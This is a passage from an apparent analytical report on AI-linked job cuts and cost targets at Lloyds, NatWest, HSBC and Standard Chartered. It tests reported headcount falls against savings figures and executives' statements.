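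These estimates are probably low. A bank can give up a surplus office only once, so the older methods may well save less than before, and more would have to come from AI. But the previous savings were made partly in the early years of generative AI, so some of that £400 million a year may already have come from it.

Nunn said about half of the bank's work on AI would go towards "differentiating and extending" what Lloyds does for customers, and the other half towards helping staff do their tasks more efficiently. He did not divide up the savings in the same way. The customer work is mainly a way to earn more, so it could improve the cost-to-income ratio without removing any jobs, and might even create some. The efficiency work is more likely to lead to job cuts.

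The most specific number about AI at Lloyds, 800 models, comes from the title of PYMNTS's *Lloyds Banking Group Mobilizes 800 AI Models to Slash Costs*. A count of models is a poor measure of their effect on work, because one model might check millions of payments for fraud while another sorts the post for a single team. The 800 might also include statistical models of the kind banks used for lending and fraud long before ChatGPT. Hours saved or calls avoided would be better evidence, but the summary of the bank's half-year results has no such figures and refers in general terms to "digital and AI leadership".

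### Jobs at Lloyds

Nunn said in July that AI was "going to impact work" and would "require us to reskill people and hire new people". Norman reports that Nunn did not say whether the savings would lead to more job losses. Lloyds' financial targets for 2027 to 2030 cover income, costs, bad loans and capital, but not staff numbers.

Judging by HSBC's figures, a bank job costs between about £66,000 and £100,000 a year. If all of the £2 billion came from jobs, Lloyds would have to cut 20,000 to 30,000 of them, a third to a half of its roughly 60,000 staff, which is very unlikely. If a quarter came from jobs, it would have to cut 5,000 to 7,600. The number would probably be nearer the top of each range, because the bottom assumes £100,000 a job, and that figure reflects HSBC's removal of many senior managers. These would be gross cuts, before counting any new hires.

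Nunn may have ordinary reasons for not giving a number. The plan runs for four years, and he may not know how many people the bank will need in 2030. Announcing a figure would also alarm staff and start an argument with their representatives before managers had decided which teams to cut. But City AM's *From mild to wild* suggests that vagueness about AI and jobs among bank chiefs in general may be a public relations strategy for putting off responsibility.

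In 2025, according to the same article, Lloyds told about 6,000 technology and engineering staff, about a tenth of the workforce, that their jobs might be at risk of redundancy. Lloyds did not necessarily cut 6,000 jobs, because employers often warn everyone in a team that they are reorganising, then keep many of them in the same or similar posts. The warning shows that Lloyds was reorganising its technology staff well before the July plan.

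Lloyds also reportedly plans to fill more than 1,000 AI-related posts. Its staff would grow by almost 2% if it filled them all from outside and made no cuts, but the total would not change if it retrained existing staff. Nunn mentioned both reskilling and hiring, which suggests a mixture, so it would be wrong to subtract all 1,000 posts from any future job cuts.

Lloyds' staff total of about 60,000 is undated, so it can't show a trend. Later totals will also be hard to interpret, because Lloyds took full ownership of Schroders Personal Wealth in late 2025 and has since bought Curve, a payments company, and staff gained through acquisitions can offset cuts elsewhere. The total for the end of 2026 will mostly reflect the old strategy, since the new savings start in 2027.

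### How many jobs has NatWest cut?

NatWest's figures are for jobs that have already gone. Norman reports that its staff count fell by about 1,000 between July and September 2026, and by 1,400 over the first nine months of the year. The first-half fall was therefore about 400, which matches the number an analyst mentioned on the July results call. The nine-month fall is 2.4% of the 58,720 staff NatWest had at the end of 2025.

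The total includes people who left because NatWest sold the business they worked for. NatWest sold Mentor, which advises small companies on employment law, human resources and health and safety, to Empowering People Group, a specialist in the same field. City AM's *Natwest sells HR advisory arm in latest structure overhaul* reported that about 220 people were expected to move to the new owner.

Norman says that about a quarter of the cuts were tied to this sale, but the sentence could refer to either the quarter's 1,000 cuts or the year's 1,400. Mentor's 220 staff are 22% of 1,000 but only 16% of 1,400, so Norman must mean the 1,000. The timing also fits, because Investing.com's *NatWest sells Mentor consultancy to Empowering People Group* said the sale should be complete in the third quarter or early in the fourth.

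| | Reported fall | Without Mentor's 220 staff | Without a quarter of the third-quarter fall (250) |
|---|---|---|---|
| July to September 2026 | 1,000 | 780 | 750 |
| January to September 2026 | 1,400 | 1,180 | 1,150 |

So NatWest's own reduction was probably about 1,150 to 1,180 over nine months, or 2% of its staff. Even this may be a little high, because NatWest completed the sale of Cushon, a workplace pensions business, in May. If the bank's staff count included Cushon's employees, some of the 400 who left in the first half also moved to a new employer.

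NatWest made a much larger addition to its staff at the end of June, when it completed its £2.7 billion purchase of Evelyn Partners, a wealth manager. The 1,400 figure excludes Evelyn's staff, which makes sense for measuring cuts, but NatWest's total headcount has probably gone up.

NatWest's cost forecasts allow a rough estimate of Evelyn's staff numbers. The bank expects to spend about £4.4 billion in the second half of 2026, including £300 million for Evelyn. That leaves about £4.1 billion for the rest of the bank, which has roughly 57,500 staff. This works out at about £71,000 per person for the six months, including non-pay costs such as computers. At the same cost per person, Evelyn would have about 4,200 staff. At twice that cost, it would have about 2,100, which is still more than NatWest has cut this year.

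NatWest's Evelyn deal will probably lead to separate job cuts later, though these would probably have little to do with AI. When NatWest announced the deal, it said it would spend £150 million on integration to save about £100 million a year. It has since raised the expected savings to about £120 million by 2030, according to NatWest Group's *Private Banking and Wealth Management Spotlight*.

NatWest was already shrinking before 2026, but more slowly. The Independent's *NatWest earnings soar after 600 roles cut across the business* reported an earlier round of cuts in its account of the third quarter of 2025. Total headcount fell by 503 in 2025, so excluding Mentor, the bank has cut more than twice as many jobs in nine months of 2026.

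NatWest's higher spending on its transformation early in the year may explain the acceleration. Katie Murray, the finance director, told investors in July that the bank had "frontloaded" its investment to speed up the changes, according to NatWest Group's *Q2 2026 Results Call Transcript* (2026). Job cuts in the following quarter fit that explanation.

It is also unclear how many of the 1,400 jobs were in Britain. In 2025 NatWest's UK workforce shrank by more than its total workforce because the bank was hiring in India. If that has continued, NatWest could have lost more than 1,400 British jobs this year. The next annual report should include a split by country.

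### What the cuts saved

Murray said NatWest had made £250 million of gross cost savings in the first half of 2026. These savings had reached about £420 million by the end of September, if that total covers all nine months. It comes from BriefTea's *NatWest Cuts 1,000 More Jobs in AI Efficiency Drive*, a short summary of a report in The Independent.

Job cuts probably account for a minority of the £420 million. Cutting 1,180 jobs at £66,000 to £100,000 each would save £78 million to £118 million in a full year, or 19% to 28% of the total. The amount saved so far must be smaller, because most of the people left after June. But 1,180 is a net figure, so the gross savings from job cuts could be larger.

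Murray also said that lower headcount had "largely offset" a 4.1% pay rise in April. This is hard to reconcile with the first-half fall of 400 employees, which is less than 0.7% of staff. If everyone cost the same, the pay rise would cost about six times as much as those departures saved. The people who left may have earned far more than average, but more likely the comparison also includes jobs lost during 2025 and perhaps savings from moving work to cheaper countries.

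NatWest expects its total costs to rise to about £8.5 billion in 2026, or £8.2 billion without Evelyn, from the £8.1 billion given for 2025 in NatWest Group's *Strategic report 2025*. Its cost-to-income ratio still improved to 46% in the first half, because income grew by 8.9% and costs by only 4.5%.

### How NatWest uses AI

NatWest has published more about how it uses AI than about how many jobs AI affects. Paul Thwaite, its chief executive, told investors in July that the bank was using AI to help customers understand their spending and to give relationship managers more information about the business clients they look after. He said AI also let the bank develop new offers for customers "in hours rather than weeks". In the same call he mentioned a partnership with ChatGPT that helps NatWest reach people earlier in their search for a mortgage. The partnership is a way to win business and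 could create work for mortgage staff.

The clearest measured result comes from Cora, NatWest's digital assistant, which has dealt with 52,000 credit card issues, according to Share Talk's *NatWest cuts 1,000 jobs in three months as AI transformation accelerates*. Customers can use Cora to sort out fraud by describing the problem in ordinary language.

Fifty-two thousand issues is a small number for a bank with 19 million retail customers. If each issue would otherwise have taken a member of staff ten minutes, Cora saved about 8,700 hours, or a year's work for five or six full-time employees. At half an hour an issue, it would be about 16 employees. If Cora handled all 52,000 in three months, these employee figures would be four times as large, but they would still explain very little of a reduction of almost 1,200. Cora also does other work, so its total effect must be greater.

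Wider use by staff could matter more. HR Grapevine's *'Transformative benefits'* (2026) reports that tens of thousands of NatWest employees use AI tools every day and that productivity has risen sharply in some teams. Daily use doesn't show how much time staff save, since someone who uses an AI tool to tidy up one email a day counts as a daily user. The bank invested £1.2 billion in 2025, but that total covers technology and data as well as AI.

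As at Barclays, the best way to test how much AI contributed to the job cuts would be to compare staff numbers in the teams that gained most from AI with those in the rest of the bank.

### What Paul Thwaite has said about jobs

Thwaite's comments on AI have become blunter. In 2025 The Independent took him to mean that AI would support employees rather than replace them. NatWest was already cutting jobs at the time, so its cuts didn't depend on expecting AI to replace people.

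In June 2026, NatWest's chief executive told a business summit hosted by The Times that AI would "to all intents and purposes" take over some existing roles. MPA's *Bank executive's artificial intelligence remarks spark calls for a concrete workforce plan* reports that he would not confirm whether NatWest's workforce of about 60,000 would be smaller in ten years, but said it was "definitely going to change". PYMNTS's *NatWest CEO Says AI Will Take Over Some Existing Banking Roles* (2026) also notes that he did not say the workforce would shrink. A bank can hand some roles to AI and still employ as many people if it creates enough other work.

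Patrick Sullivan, chief executive of the think tank Parliament Street, accused Thwaite of "scaremongering" and called for a clear plan on how AI would change jobs. His call for a plan is reasonable, because staff can't do much with a warning that doesn't say which roles are at risk or when. The charge of scaremongering looks weaker now that NatWest's headcount has fallen by about 1,000 in the three months after June, although it isn't clear how much of that fall was due to AI.

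NatWest is at least training its staff to use AI. A few days after the summit, Ingham (2026) reported in *Natwest to school all 60,000 staff in the ethics of AI* that the whole workforce would take a course developed with the University of Edinburgh. The course may help staff use AI responsibly in their current jobs, but that is different from preparing them for another job if theirs disappears.

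Thwaite was more measured with investors in July. An analyst noted that NatWest was using more AI and had 400 fewer staff, and asked whether the change was structural and how low the retail bank's cost-to-income ratio could go. Thwaite said some of the opportunities to save came from AI, "but not exclusively", and that he did not see AI as "the Hail Mary" (a last desperate attempt to win). He said nothing specific about headcount. His answer resembles Venkatakrishnan's description of AI at Barclays as the icing rather than the cake.

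When NatWest announced in October that it had reduced its headcount by 1,000, Thwaite said that roles were changing. Share Talk reports that he also said the bank was creating AI-specific jobs and wanted its employees to have the right skills. According to BriefTea, he would not say whether more cuts were coming, and he did not say how many of the 1,000 he attributed to AI. He also said the bank had bought some businesses and sold others, and those deals account for more than a fifth of that quarter's fall.

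NatWest's 1,000 jobs had gone by the end of September, before the Budget in late October raised taxes on banks, so higher taxes are not a good explanation for the cuts. The Budget doubled an extra tax on bank profits from 3% to 6% for 15 months from January 2027. The bank was not in trouble either. It made an operating profit of £2.2 billion before tax in the third quarter, about 2% more than a year earlier. *Natwest shares slump after muted quarter* (Norman, 2026) shows that investors were still unimpressed.

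### Savings targets and staff numbers

Lloyds and NatWest are both aiming for a cost-to-income ratio below 45%, NatWest by 2028 and Lloyds by 2030. NatWest's ratio is already 46%, and Thwaite says the bank's ambitions go further. Neither bank has published a target for staff numbers. NatWest has cut 1,180 jobs but hasn't said how many more it intends to cut. Lloyds has a savings target of £2 billion but hasn't said how many jobs it will cut to meet it, so the target is not yet evidence of any job losses.

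## How is HSBC reducing its workforce?

Press reports often combine HSBC's reorganisation with separate, later cuts linked to AI. Georges Elhedery began the reorganisation after he became chief executive in September 2024, and HSBC has published savings and staff totals that show some of the results. Most of what is known about the AI-linked cuts comes from unnamed sources.

### Elhedery's reorganisation

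Elhedery regrouped HSBC into four businesses, sold or closed operations that did not fit them, and removed senior managers. Business Chief's *HSBC CEO May Consider 20,000 Job Cuts as AI Reshapes Banking* quotes him as wanting a "simpler, more dynamic, agile structure".

In August 2026 HSBC raised the programme's savings target from $1.5 billion a year to about $2 billion, without raising the $1.8 billion it had allowed for restructuring costs. It plans to use the extra savings to expand its four businesses, so the higher target won't necessarily reduce its total costs.

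By late October HSBC had taken steps to save $1.9 billion a year, according to the Hong Kong financial channel now財經's *【削減成本】滙控CFO郭珮瑛：即將完成20億美元削成本計劃*. Pam Kaur, the finance director, attributed the savings to the new structure, fewer duplicated roles, changes in senior posts, and simpler products and processes. She did not mention AI in the remarks the channel quoted, and most of the changes she listed don't require it.

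HSBC had arranged $1.7 billion of annual savings by June 2026. At Elhedery's rate of about 4,400 jobs for $600 million, that would equal about 12,500 job cuts, but HSBC's staff had fallen by only about 5,100 since the start of 2025. Hiring explains part of the gap, but some people had probably not left yet, and some of the savings may not have come from job cuts.

### The fall in staff numbers

*滙控香港年半大減逾千人手 英國減幅更達10% 集團回應：繼續精簡架構* (2026), an article on the Hong Kong news site 星島頭條, reported that HSBC's staff fell by 5,143 in the 18 months to June 2026, including 2,559 in the first half of 2026. HSBC's own figures match this total. The bank had 211,130 full-time-equivalent staff (FTE) in June 2025, after a fall of 174 in six months, so it started 2025 with 211,304. By June 2026 it had 206,161, a fall of 2.4% over the 18 months.

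Like NatWest's reported fall, this net figure includes people who moved to a new employer when the bank sold their business. In the first half of 2026, HSBC completed the sale of its UK life insurer, its South African business and its retail bank in Sri Lanka, and finished closing its retail bank in Bangladesh. It has also agreed or announced sales in Indonesia, Egypt and Singapore, and plans to sell its business in Malta, so its headcount will probably keep falling for a while even if AI replaces no staff.

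HSBC's workforce was already shrinking before the reorganisation. Business Chief puts it at around 220,000 at the end of 2023, which implies a fall of nearly 9,000 in 2024, much more than in the following 18 months. Elhedery took over only in September 2024, so his programme can't have caused all of that year's fall.

| Full-time-equivalent staff | June 2025 | December 2025 | June 2026 | Change in six months | Change in 12 months |
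|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK | 32,768 | 32,294 | 30,582 | −5.3% | −6.7% |
| Hong Kong | 26,082 | 25,639 | 25,529 | −0.4% | −2.1% |
| India | 46,162 | 47,423 | 48,114 | +1.5% | +4.2% |
| Everywhere else | 106,118 | 103,364 | 101,936 | −1.4% | −3.9% |
| Total | 211,130 | 208,720 | 206,161 | −1.2% | −2.4% |

### Why UK staff fell faster

HSBC's headcount in the UK fell by 1,712 in the first half of 2026. This was two-thirds of the bank's worldwide net fall, although the UK had less than a sixth of its employees. HSBC's "UK" business, which is not the same as its workforce in the country, gained 1,337 staff over the same six months.

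星島頭條 reports that HSBC's UK workforce fell 10% over 18 months. That would mean HSBC had about 34,000 UK staff at the end of 2024 and lost about 3,400 of them by June 2026. Its interim report confirms 2,186 of those losses, in the 12 months to June 2026. The other 1,200 or so would have to have come in the first half of 2025. HSBC's worldwide total barely changed in that period, so it would have had to add about 1,000 staff elsewhere, which is plausible because it was expanding in India.

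HSBC has not published a breakdown of the fall in UK staff by cause, but several parts of the reorganisation affected Britain more than most countries. Its head office is in London, so many of the duplicated senior roles were probably there. HSBC also stopped advising on mergers and arranging share sales in the UK, Europe and the US. The sale of the life insurer came in the same six months as the sharpest drop in UK staff and could account for a noticeable part of it.

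The bank's restructuring costs also suggest that the job cuts are focused on head office. Of the $318 million it spent in the first half of 2026, it charged $192 million to its Corporate Centre and only $9 million to its UK business, which serves British households and companies. This is weak evidence, because a bank can record costs centrally for jobs cut elsewhere.

HSBC added 1,952 staff in India in the year to June, almost as many as it lost in Britain. Some of the British work may have moved there, but the Indian staff serve the whole group, so the similar numbers could be a coincidence. HSBC's commentary on its staff numbers does not mention AI as a cause.

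### The reported 20,000 job cuts

In March 2026 Bloomberg reported that HSBC was considering cuts over several years that could affect about 20,000 roles, or a tenth of its workforce. This is the largest figure linked to AI at HSBC, but it is unconfirmed. Bloomberg's sources were people familiar with the matter, who described the discussions as preliminary. China Daily's *HSBC 'mulls deep job cuts from multiyear AI-fueled overhaul'* (2026), which carried the report, says that Elhedery was counting on AI to shrink the middle and back offices. Staff in global service centres who don't deal with clients were among the most exposed.

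HSBC had made no final decisions and did not immediately respond to Reuters, according to The Standard's *HSBC weighs deep job cuts as AI overhaul unfolds Bloomberg News reports*. Some headlines went further than the evidence, including GB News' *Major bank plans 20,000 job cuts in AI drive to cut costs*, which presents cuts under consideration as planned. A role that AI "affects" may also change without disappearing.

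Scottish Financial News' *HSBC considers 20,000 job cuts as Elhedery bets on AI* describes a three-to-five-year plan that might include not replacing some people who leave. Cutting 20,000 jobs over that period would mean losing about 4,000 to 6,700 a year. HSBC's staff fell by 4,969 in the year to June 2026, so if the 20,000 is a net figure, the bank could reach it by shrinking at roughly its present pace. It could also make many of the cuts without redundancies. Assuming 5% of staff left each year, HSBC would lose about 10,000 people annually and could cut 20,000 jobs in four years by replacing only half of them.

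GB News applied the same 10% to about 34,700 UK staff and suggested that about 3,500 of the jobs could be in Britain. HSBC's own count of its UK staff was 32,294 at the end of 2025 and 30,582 by June, so 10% would now be about 3,100. That estimate is also doubtful, because it assumes HSBC would spread the cuts evenly. If they fell mainly in service centres, India could lose more jobs than the UK.

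At a conference in the week of the Bloomberg report, Kaur said HSBC could use AI in customer service, identity checks and the monitoring of transactions for suspicious payments. Monitoring software flags unusual payments for staff to investigate, but many turn out to be innocent. If AI could reliably dismiss half of the false alarms, investigators would have far fewer cases to read, though someone would still have to check that it wasn't dismissing real crimes.

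Elhedery has not publicly confirmed or ruled out a cut of this size. *HSBC set to axe UK wealth jobs as AI takes hold* (Norman, 2026) quotes him as telling an investor event in May that generative AI "will destroy certain jobs and will create new jobs". He said he needed 200,000 colleagues "with us on this journey" and that the number left at the end "isn't the problem". He acknowledged that the workforce might shrink, but gave no number or date.

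### The cuts in UK wealth management

The most detailed report of AI-linked cuts at HSBC concerns its UK wealth management business. In October 2026 the Financial Times, citing people familiar with the plans, reported that HSBC would cut about half of the management and specialist roles there and up to about 70% of its financial advisers, as part of a push to use AI to serve wealthy clients. One source called the cuts deep, wide and brutal, according to the Russian news agency ПРАЙМ's *HSBC планирует масштабные сокращения в своем подразделении, пишут СМИ* (2026), which adds that José Carvalho, the division's head, had left the month before.

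HSBC said in a statement that it would keep developing its UK wealth business and offer more digital products and services as customers' needs changed, according to the Hong Kong newspaper 香港商報's *滙豐英國財管業務據報裁員、波及所有部門 財務顧問裁減7成人手 以AI服務高端客* (2026). The statement did not confirm the percentages or mention job cuts or AI. Citing a person who knew of the plans, the newspaper also reported that HSBC was consulting on the changes and that the people affected were expected to leave at the end of October.

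The number of people is also uncertain, because HSBC does not disclose how many staff work in wealth management. Norman refers to a shake-up for "hundreds" of relationship managers and advisers. *HSBC plans 200 new hires at UK wealth management business*, a 2025 post on the investing app Getquin, gives a rough idea of the team's size, mentioning 400 relationship and wealth managers before the planned hiring. The post is a poor source because it says HSBC planned to "halve" the team by hiring 200 people, when it presumably means increase it by half.

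If the team had 400 to 600 people and HSBC cut 50% to 70% of them, 200 to 420 jobs would go. This is only a rough estimate, because the figure of 400 may leave out some managers and specialists, and HSBC may be keeping many of its relationship managers. Cuts of that size would be drastic for the team but would amount to about 1% of HSBC's UK staff, and at most a quarter of the UK jobs that went in the first half of the year.

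None of the reports specifies which of the advisers' tasks AI would take over. The best clue is in HSBC's *Our strategy built on trust accelerated with AI*, which describes a tool that gives relationship managers current market information and investment strategies tailored to each client. Specialists and advisers do some of that work now, so the bank may need fewer specialists if relationship managers can get suggested portfolios from the tool. But HSBC also promises to keep human judgement and accountability "at the core", and a tool that assists relationship managers is not by itself a reason to remove 70% of advisers. HSBC may also expect more customers to invest through its app or manage without personal advice.

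The reported cuts would reverse a hiring drive from two years earlier, when HSBC aimed to double the assets it managed for these customers to £100 billion by the end of 2030, according to 香港商報. Those assets stood at just over £62 billion at the end of 2025 and would need to grow by about 10% a year to reach the target. That is demanding but possible, so a failure to attract money does not look like the main reason for the cuts, though the business may have been less profitable than HSBC wanted.

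HSBC executives have also said that hiring continues. Earlier in 2026, an HSBC wealth executive named Chan declined to comment on possible job cuts but said recruitment of wealth managers was "proceeding as planned", according to Oman Observer's *Banks aiming a high position in UK's wealth market*. In late October, three weeks after the Financial Times report, Kaur described UK wealth management as one of the group's priorities and said it was still adding staff, according to a now財經 headline.

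Both accounts could be true if HSBC is dismissing advisers while hiring relationship managers, which would make the gross cut larger than the net one. Staff numbers for the wealth business would show whether this is happening, but the bank's published totals are too broad, because a loss of 300 advisers would be hard to spot among 30,000 UK employees.

### The Google agreement and the new AI jobs

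As part of its AI programme, HSBC announced an agreement with Google Cloud, Google's computing business, in June 2026. Norman (2026), in *HSBC targets $100m in savings with Google Cloud AI tie-up*, reports that the deal should allow AI to complete 200 more tasks. The first uses will be in personalised wealth management, financial crime control and client services. Two of these overlap with areas where HSBC may cut jobs: wealth management and the monitoring work Kaur described in March.

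HSBC will also use the technology to sort through ideas for AI projects and pick the most valuable, which it expects to "make or save" at least $100 million. If all $100 million came from cutting jobs rather than from extra income, and each job cost $136,000, as those cut in 2025 did, HSBC would cut about 735 jobs, or 0.4% of its workforce. By comparison, cutting 20,000 jobs at HSBC's average cost of about $89,000 would save almost $1.8 billion a year. The Google agreement is much too small to justify cuts on that scale, although HSBC has other AI projects and $100 million is a minimum.

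HSBC is also creating some jobs. It appointed David Rice as its first chief AI officer from 1 April 2026, and his work includes giving all staff access to generative AI tools, according to Human Resources Online's *HSBC appoints first Chief AI Officer*. In July the bank said it would hire more than 100 AI specialists in Singapore, where it planned to open a global AI centre later in the year. Taipei Times' *HSBC announces plan to hire 100 AI specialists* (2026) reports that the centre will start with digital payments and AI agents for treasury work (managing a company's cash). It will also train people in data science, language technology and AI oversight.

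The Singapore jobs are unlikely to help many of the people HSBC is letting go. The UK has already lost about 17 jobs, in the first half of 2026, for every specialist the bank plans to hire in Singapore. A financial adviser in Leeds would also have to change careers and move abroad to take one of the new jobs.

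## What did Standard Chartered commit to five months before Barclays?

On 19 May 2026 Standard Chartered said it would cut more than 15% of the jobs in its corporate (support) functions by 2030. Press reports put the cuts at nearly 8,000 jobs. The bank linked them to automation and AI. Most of the jobs are probably outside Britain. The bank also expects to hire elsewhere, so its total workforce may shrink by much less than 8,000.

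### Why the bank belongs in the comparison

Standard Chartered has little retail business in the UK, but it is a British company. It is incorporated in England and Wales, according to its *Full-year and fourth quarter 2025 results* (2026), and its shares trade in London and Hong Kong. Speaking in Hong Kong, the bank's largest market, chief executive Bill Winters told investors that "our network is our home market", according to a transcript from Standard Chartered (2026).

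Standard Chartered's plan is a poor guide to British jobs, but it belongs in the comparison because it is unusually specific, with a percentage, a deadline and an open reference to AI. Lloyds and NatWest have published no target for staff numbers, and the 20,000 cuts reported at HSBC are unconfirmed. City AM described the banking sector as "rocked" by the plan, and Barclays' executives had five months to see the reaction before they announced their own 5,000 cuts.

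### The 15% target

Standard Chartered's notes for the media (2026) give the target as a percentage of corporate function roles. Tanuj Kapilashrami, the chief operating officer, told investors in a presentation (Standard Chartered, 2026) that this covered "technology, operations, all of our support areas". Neither document gives a number of jobs.

The number of jobs comes from press reports. *StanChart targets higher return, to reduce more than 7,000 roles by 2030* (Li, 2026), a Reuters report, gives about 51,000 support staff in June 2025, and 15% of that is 7,650. Caproasia's *$57 Billion Standard Chartered Bank CEO Bill Winters Issues Apology* (2026) gives 52,000, and 15% of that is 7,800. Both results are minimums because the target is "more than" 15%. On Reuters' count, about 62% of the bank's roughly 82,000 employees are support staff, and 7,650 jobs would be about 9% of all staff.

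In their remarks, the executives did not give the date from which the 15% is measured, which affects how many jobs are left to cut. The bank was already well into an efficiency programme called Fit for Growth, which should save $1.3 billion and finish at the end of 2026. If, for example, 1,500 support jobs had gone between June 2025 and May 2026, the bank would have about 6,150 left to cut measuring from June 2025, or about 7,400 measuring from May 2026.

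Kapilashrami spoke of a reduction in headcount and said the back office would be 15% smaller. Read literally, that is a net figure for the support functions, so the bank would have to offset any hiring there with more cuts. If it hired 2,000 AI engineers in those functions, for example, it would have to cut 9,650 other support jobs to reach a net reduction of 7,650. The net fall across the whole bank should be smaller, because the target excludes hiring in client-facing businesses. A spokesperson told WealthBriefingAsia that the cuts did not apply to client-facing wealth management and private banking.

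### The operations centres

Standard Chartered does much of its support work in shared centres, which it calls Global Business Services. Kapilashrami said "capability centres" of this kind hold 43% of the bank's headcount, or about 35,000 people. *渣打CEO回应AI失业潮* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, names Chennai, Bengaluru, Kuala Lumpur and Warsaw as the centres the cuts will affect most. The bank has not confirmed this, and told Human Resources Online it would not give guidance for individual markets.

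The list is plausible, since Kapilashrami said that having so many people and processes in the same places made it much easier to standardise work, automate it and use AI on a large scale. Kapilashrami, who presented the target, now runs much of the work it covers. In October she added the centres to her responsibilities, along with payments processing, trade operations and reconciliation (checking that different sets of records match), according to Standard Chartered's *Management Team Update*.

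Other offices will probably lose jobs too. Even if everyone in the centres counts as support staff, about 16,000 support staff work elsewhere, presumably including some at the London head office. A 15% cut spread evenly would remove about 5,300 jobs in the centres and 2,400 elsewhere.

Some press reports attributed more of the cuts to AI than the bank did. HRreview's *Bill Winters on ‘lower-value human capital’* describes them as mainly a response to AI, while the bank also mentioned a simpler operating model and workforce planning in its notes. Noelle Eder, the head of technology and operations, said output per full-time employee in operations had risen by 30% over the past couple of years. That would let the bank handle the same workload with 23% fewer people in operations, a bigger cut than it now plans for its support functions as a whole. The bank was still building its AI platform for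 part of that time, so standard systems and ordinary automation probably produced much of the gain.

AI already does some of the support work. In Singapore and India, AI agents coordinate the onboarding of new employees, and people make the final decisions. Kapilashrami said this had reduced the effort for hiring managers by 35%, and that the bank was using what it learned to decide the size of its human resources operations. This is a more direct link between an AI tool and staff numbers than Barclays has described, though only in one small part of the bank.

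It may be hard to tell later how many of the cuts were due to AI. Winters told investors that the bank had not separated out its AI spending because almost every process now had an AI component, according to a second transcript from Standard Chartered (2026).

### "Lower-value human capital"

Winters's description of the plan caused an outcry. He said it was not cost cutting, and Banking Dive quotes him as saying the bank was "replacing, in some cases, lower-value human capital" with the capital it was investing. Economists use "human capital" to mean people's skills and knowledge, and a bank that buys software to do a clerk's work is replacing one kind of capital with another. But to the clerk, the phrase sounds like a judgement on the person. Eder made a similar point at the same event, but about the work rather than the people, saying the bank was targeting "work that has low value".

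His claim about cost cutting was also doubtful. Answering another question that day, Winters said the aim was not to cut costs, "although that will be the result, for sure". The bank wants a cost-to-income ratio of 57% in 2028. Alliance News' *StanChart to axe jobs amid greater AI usage* (2026) reports that it also wants a return on tangible equity of more than 15% that year, up from 11.9% in 2025. Li reports that the bank is relying partly on the job cuts to get there.

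The critics included Halimah Yacob, a former president of Singapore, who called the remark disturbing, and Jamie Dimon, JPMorgan's chief executive, who thought Winters had put it badly. 凤凰网 reports both comments, citing Banking Dive. Winters tried to calm his staff with an internal memo, covered in Marketing-Interactive's *StanChart's internal memo softens the tone, but does it fix the trust?*, and published a transcript of his remarks to give the context.

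On 22 May he apologised on LinkedIn for his wording, but the target stayed in place. FStech's *Standard Chartered CEO apologises for calling workforce ‘lower-value human capital’* quotes him as writing that he had received a lot of support for his message but knew his choice of words had "caused upset to some colleagues". "For that I am sorry," he added.

The Hong Kong Monetary Authority, which supervises the territory's banks, reportedly asked Standard Chartered whether it was using AI as a cover for layoffs. 凤凰网 does not report how the bank answered or whether the authority took action. Unite later raised a similar suspicion about Barclays.

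Standard Chartered's operating income rose 9% in the first quarter of 2026 to a record $5.9 billion, so it was not cutting jobs to survive. But a bank that is doing well may still want lower costs, so the results do not settle the question. Investors seem to have liked the plan, since the bank's Hong Kong shares rose 2.5% on the day.

### The 25,000 replaced roles

Winters returned to the subject on 3 November 2026, at a summit in Hong Kong hosted by the same authority. He acknowledged that people were afraid of AI but said the bank had been through something similar before. He said it had about 100,000 staff, the same as when he joined 11 years earlier, and that in that time automation had removed about 25,000 roles and other roles had replaced them. IT之家's *渣打银行CEO温特斯谈AI冲击就业* (2026) gives the same figures.

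If Winters is right, the gross reduction was 25,000 roles, or about 2,300 a year, and the net reduction was zero. The 2030 target of 7,650 is about 1,700 a year from May 2026, so the planned cuts are no faster than the automation he says the bank has already absorbed. This comparison makes the planned cuts look slightly slower than they are, because the 1,700 is probably net of new hiring in the support functions, while the 2,300 is before any hiring.

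His total of 100,000 is hard to reconcile with other counts. Miami Herald's *Standard Chartered CEO sends layoff message to bank employees* puts the workforce at approximately 80,000, close to the 82,000 in market data. Winters may have included contractors and agency staff. If he counted them in both years, the comparison would still hold. But if he included them only in today's figure, the number of employees would have fallen by nearly a fifth from 100,000 in 2015. Neither account of his remarks explains whom he counted.

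A steady total can also hide jobs moving from one country to another, as NatWest's small overall fall did in 2025. Winters did not say where the 25,000 new roles were. Kapilashrami said in her May presentation that Singapore and India accounted for more than half of the bank's hiring demand, but she gave no figure for 2015, so it is unclear how far the jobs moved while Winters was in charge.

He also did not say who got the new roles. Kapilashrami said that existing staff who had retrained or changed jobs filled more than half of the new positions last year, up from less than 30% about 18 months ago. If the share had been 30% for all 11 years, existing staff would have taken 7,500 of the 25,000 replacement roles, and outside hires the other 17,500. Some of the 7,500 would also have come from teams that automation had not affected, since anyone in the bank can apply for a vacancy.

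The bank has also been selling retail businesses in some of its smaller markets. Its total headcount stayed level after the staff of those businesses left, so it must have hired other people. Winters' figures leave those changes out.

### Could the total hold steady until 2030?

The bank's targets suggest that its total staff might not change much by 2028. It wants income per employee to rise by 20% by then, and Manus Costello, the finance director, expects income to grow by 5% to 7% a year. The table shows the staff numbers these figures imply, assuming that both run from 2025 and that the bank started with 82,000 employees.

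| Yearly income growth | Total income growth by 2028 | Implied change in staff | Jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 15.8% | −3.5% | −2,900 |
| 6% | 19.1% | −0.7% | −600 |
| 7% | 22.5% | +2.1% | +1,700 |

At 6% growth, the bank could remove thousands of support jobs and still employ almost as many people. If half of the 7,650 cuts came by 2028, the rest of the bank would have to add about 3,200 jobs, or roughly 10%. That may be too optimistic, because the bank told the press that more client-facing work would "somewhat" mitigate the cuts, which sounds like a partial offset. The calculation also stops in 2028, two years before the deadline for the cuts.

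New jobs may not replace old ones as they did before. Winters said in May that the bank had invested massively in financial crime compliance, going back 10 to 15 years. That work probably created many support jobs early in his time as chief executive. The bank now wants AI to do more compliance work, including monitoring controls and keeping up with changes in regulation, so compliance is less likely to take in people who lose other jobs. Kapilashrami also said the bank wanted to stop its headcount from growing in line with business volume.

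CNA's *Standard Chartered CEO calls for AI guardrails* (2026) reports that Winters said in October that human judgement remained key to jobs. That is more reassuring for staff who advise clients than for those who process payments. Katherine Lei, an analyst at JPMorgan, had raised this problem in May, when she said it was "a very ideal picture" for AI to handle processes while people handled relationships, and that some existing staff might not suit the new arrangement.

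Kapilashrami replied that the bank would help people retrain for jobs inside or outside it, which implies that some will have to leave. In November Winters said the bank was happy to train its staff and could attract new people if those it trained left. Neither said how many people in the affected jobs the bank expected to keep.

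## How do the cuts compare on the same measure?

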